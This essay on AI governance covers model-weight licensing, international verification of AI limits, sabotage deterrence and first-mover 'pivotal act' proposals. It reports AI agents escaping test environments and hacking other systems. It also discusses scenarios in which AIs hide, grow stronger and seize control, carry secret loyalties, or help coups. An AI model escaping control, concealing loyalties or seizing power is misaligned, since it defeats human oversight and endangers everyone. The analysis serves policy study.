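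Requiring a licence to release weights might also conflict with American free-speech law. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but advises lawmakers to include protections for speech in any licensing scheme.

### The law in late 2026

The European Union has the broadest binding powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps as soon as December, over the AI agents that escaped their test environments and hacked other systems, according to Reuters, citing Bloomberg. Some lawyers think a research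 exemption protects the companies.

These penalties are serious for a company with European customers, but they do little to deter somebody who uploads an altered model under a false name, or a foreign developer with no business in Europe.

Compliance with American policy is officially voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the government had shown with Anthropic what it could do to a company. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) therefore calls the arrangement licensing in practice. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in November,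 according to The Information, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the tests are.

On 29 September 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). This could help companies that are rushing, because they would know that their main American rivals faced the same audits. The accord does not apply to anyone who has not signed it, including every Chinese developer.

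China's government has more direct power over the best open-weight models than any other government, because most of their developers are Chinese. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source", but also to keep AI secure and controllable. In August, Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government had not yet decided how to balance these goals.

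The export controls that China proposed on 16 October are more lenient towards openly released technology. The draft covers 23 technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, and would restrict deploying certain models abroad. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). If the final version keeps these terms, officials could still examine a new model before its developer publishes the weights. How much that would protect people in other countries depends on what the officials look for, since a model that doesn't harm China's interests could still help criminals elsewhere.

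### Does restriction make AI less visible?

Gomes argues that restricting access to models can move the danger elsewhere. People who lose an approved service may turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or models on their own computers, where nobody keeps records. Gomes also expects restriction to make poorer countries more dependent on a few foreign companies. Only 39 countries have public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. In the other countries, a downloaded model may be the only AI people can run and adapt for themselves.

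The argument that restrictions push AI into less visible places is stronger than the evidence for it. Gomes cites a smuggling network that shipped at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, which shows that some buyers evade controls but not how many others gave up. He also cites the growth of Hugging Face to over two million public models, but people could freely publish and download models during that time, so restrictions on models can't explain the growth. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools, but people who break an office rule may behave differently when facing a national law.

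Whether a restriction backfires depends on how many people switch to another model and how well their use was monitored before. Suppose 1,000 criminals use a hosted model and its owner stops 700 of them, so 300 succeed. If the government withdraws the model and 400 of the criminals switch to one that nobody monitors, more succeed than before. If only 200 switch, fewer succeed. The argument that restrictions backfire is therefore strongest for hosted models such as Fable 5 and much weaker for open-weight models, because nobody monitors a model on a private computer.

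The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June was a natural test, but critics have concluded more from it than it supports. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* says the 18-day shutdown helped Chinese developers of open-weight models and revealed a "kill switch" that would discourage other countries from relying on American AI. The claim about discouraging other countries is persuasive, because a hospital abroad can't rely on a service that another government may switch off overnight. The claim about Chinese developers needs better evidence. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 before the order, so its release the next day is no evidence that the order caused it. A count of customers who left during the shutdown and did not return would be more informative.

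Restriction could also entrench a few firms, because a large company can pay for lawyers and auditors and absorb a 30-day wait more easily than a university can. The share of compute held by the five biggest owners had already risen from 63 to 71 per cent in less than two years, though regulation is unlikely to be the main cause, since the rise came during a huge building boom with hardly any licensing of models. A compute threshold could spare small developers most of the burden, but lowering it to keep up with better algorithms would gradually bring them under the rules again.

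Open models can create dependence too. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's free models to Huawei's earlier expansion in telecoms. A company gives away the weights and sells the products around them. Still, a country that has downloaded a model can keep running it after a dispute with the supplier, which Anthropic's foreign customers could not do in June.

Opponents of a ban on dangerous open-weight models also say that nobody could enforce it, since law-abiding users would comply and criminals would download the files abroad. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* compares this to the claim that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. The comparison is fair for casual users, because making something harder to get deters some people. But model files, unlike guns, can be copied, so one determined person with a model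 can supply everyone else.

Gomes would put the controls into new chips instead of restricting who may have the weights. The chips would keep a signed record of large training runs, tie the most capable models to registered machines, and lose some of their abilities if they failed to check in regularly. Older chips without these features would remain in use for years. The plan also needs Nvidia and TSMC to cooperate, so it would rely on the same concentration that worries Gomes. And a record of large training runs would not show whether someone had removed a model's safeguards.

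## Could rival states agree on limits and check that they are kept?

Rival states could agree to limit AI, and they could probably detect large violations, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. Small violations would be much harder to find. No such agreement exists. As of early December 2026, the United States and China, whose companies build most of the strongest models, have agreed to talk about AI risks, to open a channel for incidents and to keep humans involved in major military decisions.

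### Racing or holding back

Suppose countries A and B must each decide whether to race towards much more powerful AI or hold back. Each gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race, since racing is expensive and neither pulls ahead. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back does not solve it, because each country would gain by breaking its promise.

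The sums change if racing endangers the racer too. Suppose any race, by one country or both, has a probability *r* of ending in a catastrophe that costs each country 20. Racing alone is then worth

5(1 − *r*) − 20*r*

which falls below 3 once *r* is above 8 per cent. Beyond that point each country would rather hold back, provided the other does too. If the other races, it still prefers to race, because the danger exists anyway and falling behind makes things worse. This is a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, while any of them could catch a hare alone.

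| What the countries do | A's payoff with no risk | A's payoff with a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Only A races | 5 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | −2.4 |
| Only B races | 1 | −3.2 |

In a stag hunt, each country does best by doing what it expects the other to do. The more dangerous a race is, the less the two countries need to trust each other to hold back. If the risk from racing is 20 per cent, country A should hold back when it sees more than a 21 per cent chance that country B will too. If the risk is 10 per cent, that threshold rises to 64 per cent.

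The severity of the catastrophe also matters. If the loss were 95 instead of 20, the dilemma would become a stag hunt at a risk of only 2 per cent. But this applies only if the danger comes from the technology itself, for example from an AI that escapes its developers' control. A government that fears only what its rival would do with powerful AI has no such reason to hold back, because its own racing does not expose it to that danger.

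Both governments have to see the danger. If A puts the risk at 20 per cent and B puts it at 2 per cent, B expects a payoff of 4.5 from racing alone, so it races. A then does better to race as well. Evidence that persuades a sceptical government could do as much for an agreement as better inspections. The model assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer added a lot, A might do best to hold back even while B raced.

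### When cheating does not pay

Governments change their minds, so an agreement also needs some protection against cheating. If a country gains *G* by cheating and loses *L* when others catch it, cheating doesn't pay as long as

*G* < *pL*

where *p* is the probability of detection. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, the chance of detection must exceed 25 per cent. This assumes that the cheat keeps its gain after being caught. If it has to give the gain up, anything over 20 per cent is enough.

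That is a modest requirement, but making the loss large enough may be harder. If other countries punish only half the violations they discover, perhaps because the culprit is a major trading partner, the chance of detection must exceed 50 per cent. At that rate of punishment, no amount of inspection is enough if the gain is 50, because even a cheat certain to be caught would lose only 40 on average. A government that expects superintelligence to make it permanently dominant may well put the gain that high. The others would also have to catch it before it succeeded, since a dominant country could ignore the penalty.

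### How inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, describes six layers of checks, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to chips, and methods that depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) find that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but argue that physical access, such as data centre inspections, can often take their place.

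Inspections need no new technology. In a declared data centre, inspectors can count the chips, read the electricity meters and see how the machines are connected. Chips training a model together exchange data constantly, while chips running a model for customers can work in small groups, so an agreement could limit the cables between groups. Such a limit would be less effective now than it would once have been, because developers do much of their training by having a model attempt problems and rewarding the good attempts, which looks more like ordinary use. Inspectors also can't visit a site they don't know about, and governments may refuse to show them military code.

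A register of chips would help to reveal missing ones. Manufacturers could start recording new chips immediately, but existing chips would be harder to trace. Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power smuggled into China, for example, is a wide range. The difference between its low and high ends is enough for about 45 training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once, each lasting 100 days.

Satellites can already find large data centres by their cooling equipment, waste heat and power lines. A run of that size would use some 29,000 H100s and about 40 megawatts, including cooling. A new building drawing that much power in open country is easy to spot, but the same chips inside a 500-megawatt aluminium smelter would add only 8 per cent to its power consumption. Satellite images also do not show what the chips are computing.

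Records kept by the chips could fill that gap. In a scheme proposed by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit in 2023, each chip occasionally stores a digital fingerprint of the weights it is working on. The developer later gives a history of its training runs to inspectors, who repeat short stretches to check that the results match the fingerprints. This would expose a false history without publishing the model. But today's chips do not keep such records, and a government with its own laboratories might extract a chip's secret keys and use them to forge the records. China would also hesitate to trust a feature designed by Nvidia, as would the United States if the designer were Huawei. Monitoring devices that both countries designed and built together could overcome this mistrust, but nobody has yet shown that such devices would withstand a hostile state.

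Whistleblowers can reveal a site that every technical method has missed. Suppose a secret project employs 500 people and each has a one in a thousand chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is then 39 per cent. A government can lower that chance by hiring only people it trusts, isolating them and threatening their families.

None of these methods has to be very good if several work independently. Six methods that each had a 10 per cent chance of detecting a violation would together have a 47 per cent chance, well above the 25 per cent in the example. But a government that hides a whole site of unregistered chips defeats most of these methods at once.

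### Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them, and all other members promised not to acquire any. In return, members could get civilian nuclear technology under international inspection. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today. The treaty is part of the reason, along with American security guarantees and the cost of building a bomb.

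The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop India, Pakistan or Israel, which never joined, from acquiring nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq was a member throughout the 1980s but ran a secret enrichment programme while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament but still have their weapons.

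The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and soon set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation, which worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons programme but had no right to inspect the plant. The West learned the details only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist at Biopreparat, defected in 1989.

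This is discouraging for anyone who relies on whistleblowers. Suppose the programme averaged 20,000 staff over 16 years, and Pasechnik was the first to tell the West. At that rate, a secret AI project with 500 staff would produce a defector about once in 640 years. AI researchers in most countries are far freer to leave and talk than Soviet scientists were, but those in a closed military programme might not be.

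The Chemical Weapons Convention has done better, and it is probably the closest precedent for AI, because chemical plants make many products with both peaceful and military uses. Inspectors routinely visit civilian factories, and by 2023 they had confirmed that all declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes, had been destroyed. But Syria joined in 2013 and used sarin again in 2017. Members can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but none is known to have done so, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing.

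The largest AI training runs are about as easy to detect as a uranium enrichment plant, or possibly easier. Research on better methods is harder to detect, as biological weapons research is, because a few people can do it in an ordinary building. AI also has much more civilian value than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Countries that gave up poison gas did not have to give up a profitable industry, but a limit on AI training would cost companies a great deal of money and delay useful products.

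The biggest difference between enriched uranium and an AI model is that the model can be copied. Inspectors can weigh and seal uranium, and a country that gives its stock away no longer has it, but a country that claims to have deleted a model may have kept a copy on a portable drive. An agreement on AI therefore has to come before the dangerous model exists, so governments must accept its drawbacks before they have seen the worst of the danger.

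### A draft agreement to stop before superintelligence

MIRI's governance team has written the most detailed agreement of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances until development can continue without catastrophic risk. People could keep using current, safe AI. An earlier paper, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a similar moratorium based on principles from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

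The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than a hundredth of the largest runs so far. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and accept monitoring. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to register it and keep it at a monitored site. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴.

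Because these limits are fixed, they would cover less each year as algorithms improved. The draft therefore also prohibits research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

The research ban is the part most open to objection. It would make some computer science illegal, and inspectors would have to tell forbidden improvements from harmless ones. One reply is that the ban does not have to stop every researcher, because progress would slow considerably if the large laboratories dissolved their teams and nobody could test new ideas at scale. That seems right for methods that work only in large models, but less convincing for ideas that a student could test on one rented server, and the draft would leave small clusters unmonitored.

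A freeze would also delay new medicines and other benefits. Scher and colleagues, who take the risk of human extinction seriously, think this delay is justified. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI is a normal technology would see mostly drawbacks. Waiting has made a freeze less worthwhile on either view, because some current models can break into company networks, and a freeze adopted today would leave them in use.

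Others may worry more about who would run the agreement. An organisation that knows where every large cluster is, and can shut any of them down, would have a great deal of power, and two governments would dominate it. Giving other members a say in its decisions would reduce this danger but might slow its response to a violation. The question is hypothetical for now, since Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

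### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States might also restrain each other without signing anything. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, and that each state has less reason to try because it knows this.

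The sabotage could escalate from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds poisoning a rival's model and attacking its chip supply. In the example with no risk of catastrophe, racing alone is worth 5 and joint restraint is worth 3. If successful sabotage leaves the racer with nothing, racing is worth less on average than joint restraint once sabotage has more than a 40 per cent chance of success.

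Hendrycks and colleagues believe that sabotage is relatively easy and that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers. A large data centre is fragile and takes a long time to replace. The proposal also does not require rivals to trust each other. Its two other parts are keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors, and using AI to strengthen a country's own economy and armed forces.

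The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, while a state that sabotages a rival's AI project has to act before the danger exists, relying on intelligence about how close the rival is to it. Governments could announce in advance what they will not tolerate, such as an AI that improves itself without human supervision. But they would still need to see what is happening inside each other's laboratories, which is also the difficulty in verifying an agreement.

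The history of nuclear programmes suggests that countries hesitate to attack a powerful rival, and that sabotage usually delays a programme rather than ending it. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s and decided against it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, after which Iraq expanded its nuclear programme in secret. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran later had more than before. A delay could still be valuable if the countries used it to negotiate.

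Threats of sabotage also make inspections harder, because a government that expects an attack has good reason to hide its data centres, spread them out or put them underground, while an agreement requires it to publish their locations. But a threat could support an agreement by increasing what a country would lose if it cheated. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* draws a parallel with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the two superpowers limited defences that would have weakened deterrence. Satellites could check compliance with much of the treaty. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

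### Diplomacy in the autumn of 2026

President Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 led to an agreement to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Before the visit, Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) noted that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).

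A channel for reporting AI incidents is useful even without any limits on AI. If an agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and broke into an American power company, a prompt call from Beijing might persuade Washington that the break-in was not an attack by China.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Compliance would be hard to verify, because an outside observer can't see whether a drone waits for human approval.

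Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In the same week, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to chips, including chips rented abroad. A government that thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma behaves this way. Xi's words fit a stag hunt better, but they are weak evidence of what he believes, since a country that is behind has reason to favour limits on the one ahead anyway.

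Other governments have proposed going further. In September, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president's office published. They asked UN members to consider an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Neither the United States nor China signed.

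The Paris Call of 9 November focuses on common methods for evaluating frontier models and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers who sign it promise to be able to shut down models under their control, and they acknowledge the risk from abliteration. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The version published a day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments, now including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. It also adds "verification" to the urgent priorities.

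The Paris Call provides no way to carry out that verification between states. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the call sets no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

Two weeks later, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he asked the Security Council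 for common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). A year is very little time to negotiate a treaty, since the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade. A shared set of tests is more realistic, and countries would need one before they could agree on where to set a limit.

### Countries that stay outside

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the world's AI chips. To control the supply of new ones, the two countries would also need Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make the chips, the memory or the machines that produce them. If those countries joined, the coalition could refuse to sell chips to anyone who stayed out. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 similarly barred trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside it, and every country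 eventually joined.

Outsiders are more likely to join if they also gain something. The nuclear treaty offered them reactors. Xinhua reports that participants at the Barbados summit proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies pay for shared regional pools of chips, to give every country a basic level of computing power. A coalition could offer such pools to its members and monitor how members used the chips. Without such an offer, poorer countries might reasonably see the agreement as a way for two rich powers to keep AI for themselves.

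A country that refused to join could still use the chips it already had. A thousand H100s, which cost some tens of millions of dollars, can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. If algorithms kept improving tenfold a year, a training run of that size using next year's methods would match one of more than 10²⁶ operations using today's. Progress would probably be slower once the largest laboratories had stopped, but an agreement that ignored the holdout would only delay the problem. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let coalition members take action against a country that pursued superintelligence, even if it had never joined, so it too may depend on a threat of sabotage.

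Criminals and small groups would not sign an agreement, but they mostly use models that others have published. China's signature would matter most for limiting what these groups can use. If China and the other members stopped their companies from publishing more capable open-weight models, these groups would have only the models they had already downloaded.

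## Could the first safe AI stop unsafe ones from being built?

A safe AI could block all unsafe ones only if it became far more powerful than its rivals before they caught up. No developer today has a large enough lead to make this likely, though faster AI research could change that. Whoever controlled such an AI would also have enough power to cause a catastrophe. The idea appeals to people who doubt that every developer will be careful, or that every major state will sign a treaty and keep to it, because only one developer has to succeed.

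### Two conditions for a first-mover effect

Yudkowsky (2008) uses the term "first-mover effect" for a situation in which humanity's future depends mainly on the first AI to pass some threshold of intelligence. For this to happen, that AI must be able to wipe out humanity if it is unfriendly, and to protect humanity from later AIs if it is friendly.

The condition about a friendly AI is harder to meet. The friendly AI would have to find every dangerous project, including those that people start later, because an AI trying to kill everyone with a virus has to succeed only once.

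Yudkowsky gives three examples of thresholds. In the first, an AI becomes good enough at improving itself to reach superintelligence within weeks, and there are so few other projects that none reaches it in time. In the second, two AIs are almost equally advanced, but one learns to build molecular machines six hours before the other and uses them to disable its rival's research. In the third, an AI absorbs the internet and keeps it from other AIs, then holds them back through economic power, covert action, blackmail or persuasion.

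The internet example is outdated because many companies have already trained models on much of the public internet. There are also no longer only a few AI projects. The six-hour lead is still possible in principle, but it depends on a technology that nobody has.

### From the Sysop to the pivotal act

Yudkowsky's 2001 version was the "Sysop" (short for system operator), a friendly superintelligence that would act as the solar system's operating system. People could do as they liked with their own property, but anyone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky argued that separate communities, each run by its own AI, would go wrong whether attack or defence had the advantage. If attackers had it, the first aggressive AI would destroy the others. If defenders had it, a cruel ruler could torture people and nobody could break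 in to rescue them.

Yudkowsky wanted the friendly AI, not its programmers, to decide whether there should be a Sysop. If the AI found that no single entity could be trusted with power, it would have to leave several independent civilisations in place. Brian Atkins, who had founded the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) with Yudkowsky, saw no such alternative. In a mailing-list message that August, Atkins (2001) asked critics, "What is the stable state if not Sysop or total death?"

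Bostrom's term "singleton" partly answers that question because it covers many kinds of stable state. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its territory. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. Bostrom thought a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually.

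In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a temporary version, the "AI Nanny", which would be only somewhat more intelligent than people. It would use worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots to block dangerous technologies. It would avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand, and within 200 years it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI. It would need a lot of help from governments, because somebody would first have to give it the cameras and robots.

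In debates about AI, a "pivotal act" usually means a single step that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips used to train AI, though he offers it as a stand-in for whatever a developer would really do. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* explains that the term is defined narrowly on purpose, because people tend to stretch it to cover anything useful, such as a machine that advances mathematics and so might eventually help safety research.

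In a passage quoted in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, Yudkowsky argues that an AI that is safe only because it is weak cannot stop other developers from building unsafe ones. A developer who wants to stop them must therefore align a very powerful system on the first attempt, and in a hurry. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, on the website of their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares now reject racing because they think nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, however well-intentioned the winner is.

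### How long a lead would it take?

To stop unsafe AIs from being built, a developer with a powerful AI would have to check that the AI was safe, find rival developers, disable their projects and keep watching for new ones, all before any rival built an equally powerful AI. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai (2025) points out that burning all the GPUs would achieve little by itself, because everyone would start building new ones the next day.

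A short lead is worth more if AI speeds up research. Suppose the leader automates its research and then progresses *m* times as fast as before, while a rival *L* months behind continues at the old pace until it reaches the same point. By then the leader has made *mL* months of ordinary progress. If the rival then speeds up equally, the gap stays at that size:

| Speed of research after automation | Gap with a one-month lead | Gap with a four-month lead |
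|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 2 months | 8 months |
| 10 times as fast | 10 months | 3.3 years |
| 50 times as fast | 4.2 years | 16.7 years |

Leading companies are already months ahead of the best open-weight developers but have gained no power to stop them, so the top row does not look like enough. The bottom row might be enough, but the leader would still have only one to four calendar months to act, and every week of safety testing would come out of that time.

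Hanson doubted that any one project could pull so far ahead. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, published as a book in 2013, he imagined a company called UberTool that claims its tools are so good at improving one another that it will soon take over most of the world economy. Hanson thought investors would be right to laugh. In the 1960s, Douglas Engelbart's laboratory tried to use its computer tools to build better tools. It invented the mouse and much else, but others copied and developed its ideas, and the laboratory never gained that kind of dominance. In Hanson's view, growth comes from many innovations across the economy, and a project that trades with others does better than one that works alone.

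Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did not change the engineers' brains, whereas an AI can improve its own ability to make improvements. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates three ways this could happen: AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or run the factories that make chips. The software loop will probably come first and has the shortest delays because it requires training new models but not building new factories. Such a loop would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also describes cases in which AI only speeds up progress by some multiple, or in which the gains soon taper off.

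The evidence so far is consistent with AI multiplying the speed of progress. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. The top row of the table shows this case. In a test that Epoch AI reported in October, two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

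Yudkowsky was therefore right that AI would help improve AI, and Hanson has so far been right that the improvements would spread. A company could still be further ahead than it appears from its public models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

In the RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) simulates two competing economies thousands of times, giving one a lead of 3 to 24 months, to find out when a head start lasts. The leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years in 39 to 46 per cent of runs with a three-month lead and 58 to 62 per cent of runs with a 24-month lead. Sytsma drew the model's settings evenly from very wide ranges, so these percentages are not probabilities. One setting determines whether a technological lead reinforces itself. It does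 so across more than half of that setting's range, and 96 per cent of the runs that ended in extreme dominance used a value from that part of the range.

Even in those runs, extreme dominance took about ten years on average, which is far too slow to stop a rival who is a few months behind. A first mover would need something faster than wealth, such as sabotage.

### Who would give the order?

The alignment researcher Seth Herd thinks the first AI able to stop unsafe ones from being built will probably not do so. He expects early artificial general intelligence (AGI) to follow orders, partly because an AI that does so seems easier to build than one with good values of its own, and partly because people who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's. Whether the AI stops unsafe ones from being built would then depend on whether its owners dare to ask it to.

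Herd expects progress to be too gradual for the first safe AI to melt its rivals' chips with tiny robots. Instead, it would have to hack into other projects and then monitor the world to prevent new ones. This might fail, or might start a nuclear war if the rival was a state. A company's leaders might lack the nerve to try. A government would be more likely to try, but its attempt would also be more likely to escalate.

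If nobody acts, more and more people acquire AIs that can improve themselves. Sooner or later one owner tells an AI to hide, grow stronger and take over. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players, played only once, in which whoever attacks first wins. If each owner had an independent 1 per cent chance per year of ordering an attack, the first attack would come after an average of about 20 years with five owners and about ten weeks with 500.

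One reader objected that the argument contradicts itself, because if a pivotal act is too hard, the first attacker could not win for good either. Herd answered that an act can be possible and still be so bloody that decent people put it off until someone worse does it. That answer works if the two sides accept different amounts of destruction, because a government that wants to leave cities standing has fewer options than an attacker who doesn't care.

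Others doubted that attackers have such an advantage outside biology, or thought that very capable AI advisers would warn their owners against a fight that everyone might lose. Another reader suggested telling an obedient AI to "do the right thing", but the owner would still have to be willing to give that instruction. Herd found none of the suggestions workable. He came to think that a handful of governments with such AIs might survive for a time. The best hope, he thought, was that the first leaders to talk to a superhuman AI would be frightened enough to declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with their AIs and share the benefits.

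### Power in one place

A first mover that did act would hold power that nobody else could check. Bostrom warns that if a singleton, a single power governing the world, goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. Today a badly run country may fall behind its neighbours, lose its people to emigration or face an invasion, and its citizens can see that others live better. A singleton would face none of these pressures, and surveillance could make its rule permanent.

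Good intentions are weak protection against the misuse of power. *Why a Human (Or Group of Humans) Might Create UnFriendly AI*, a LessWrong post, argues that people who gain unlimited power will probably use it selfishly while persuading themselves that they are helping humanity. Their earlier sincerity is little evidence of how they will act, because they formed their intentions before they had such power. One reader suggested locking in the AI's goals before anyone has power over the world, but the people who write those goals already have much of that power.

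*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a country. The people most likely to do so are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. The paper's forum summary, *AI-enabled coups*, points out that even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to obey. AI that could do their work would remove this check.

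Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* lists three things that would make a coup easier: a workforce of AIs loyal only to an institution's leaders, AIs with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. A pivotal act by one company needs at least two of these. The company's AIs must obey its leaders even when most of the world would object, and rivals must not have equally capable AIs to defend themselves with. An outsider would find it very hard to tell preparations for a pivotal act from preparations for a coup.

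A coup could also help a misaligned AI gain power. In a LessWrong discussion of the study *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter notes that people who seize power with AI must trust their AIs with that power and can't easily use other people to control those AIs.

### Planning a pivotal act

The plan could do harm even if nobody carried it out. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Critch considers a company that intends to use AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by hacking them, destroying their hardware, running media campaigns against them or threatening them. The company would have to hire people willing to do such things to outsiders, and those people might later turn on each other. Staff who left would tell rivals about the plan. The rivals would fear for their property and perhaps their lives, so they would race harder and take more risks.

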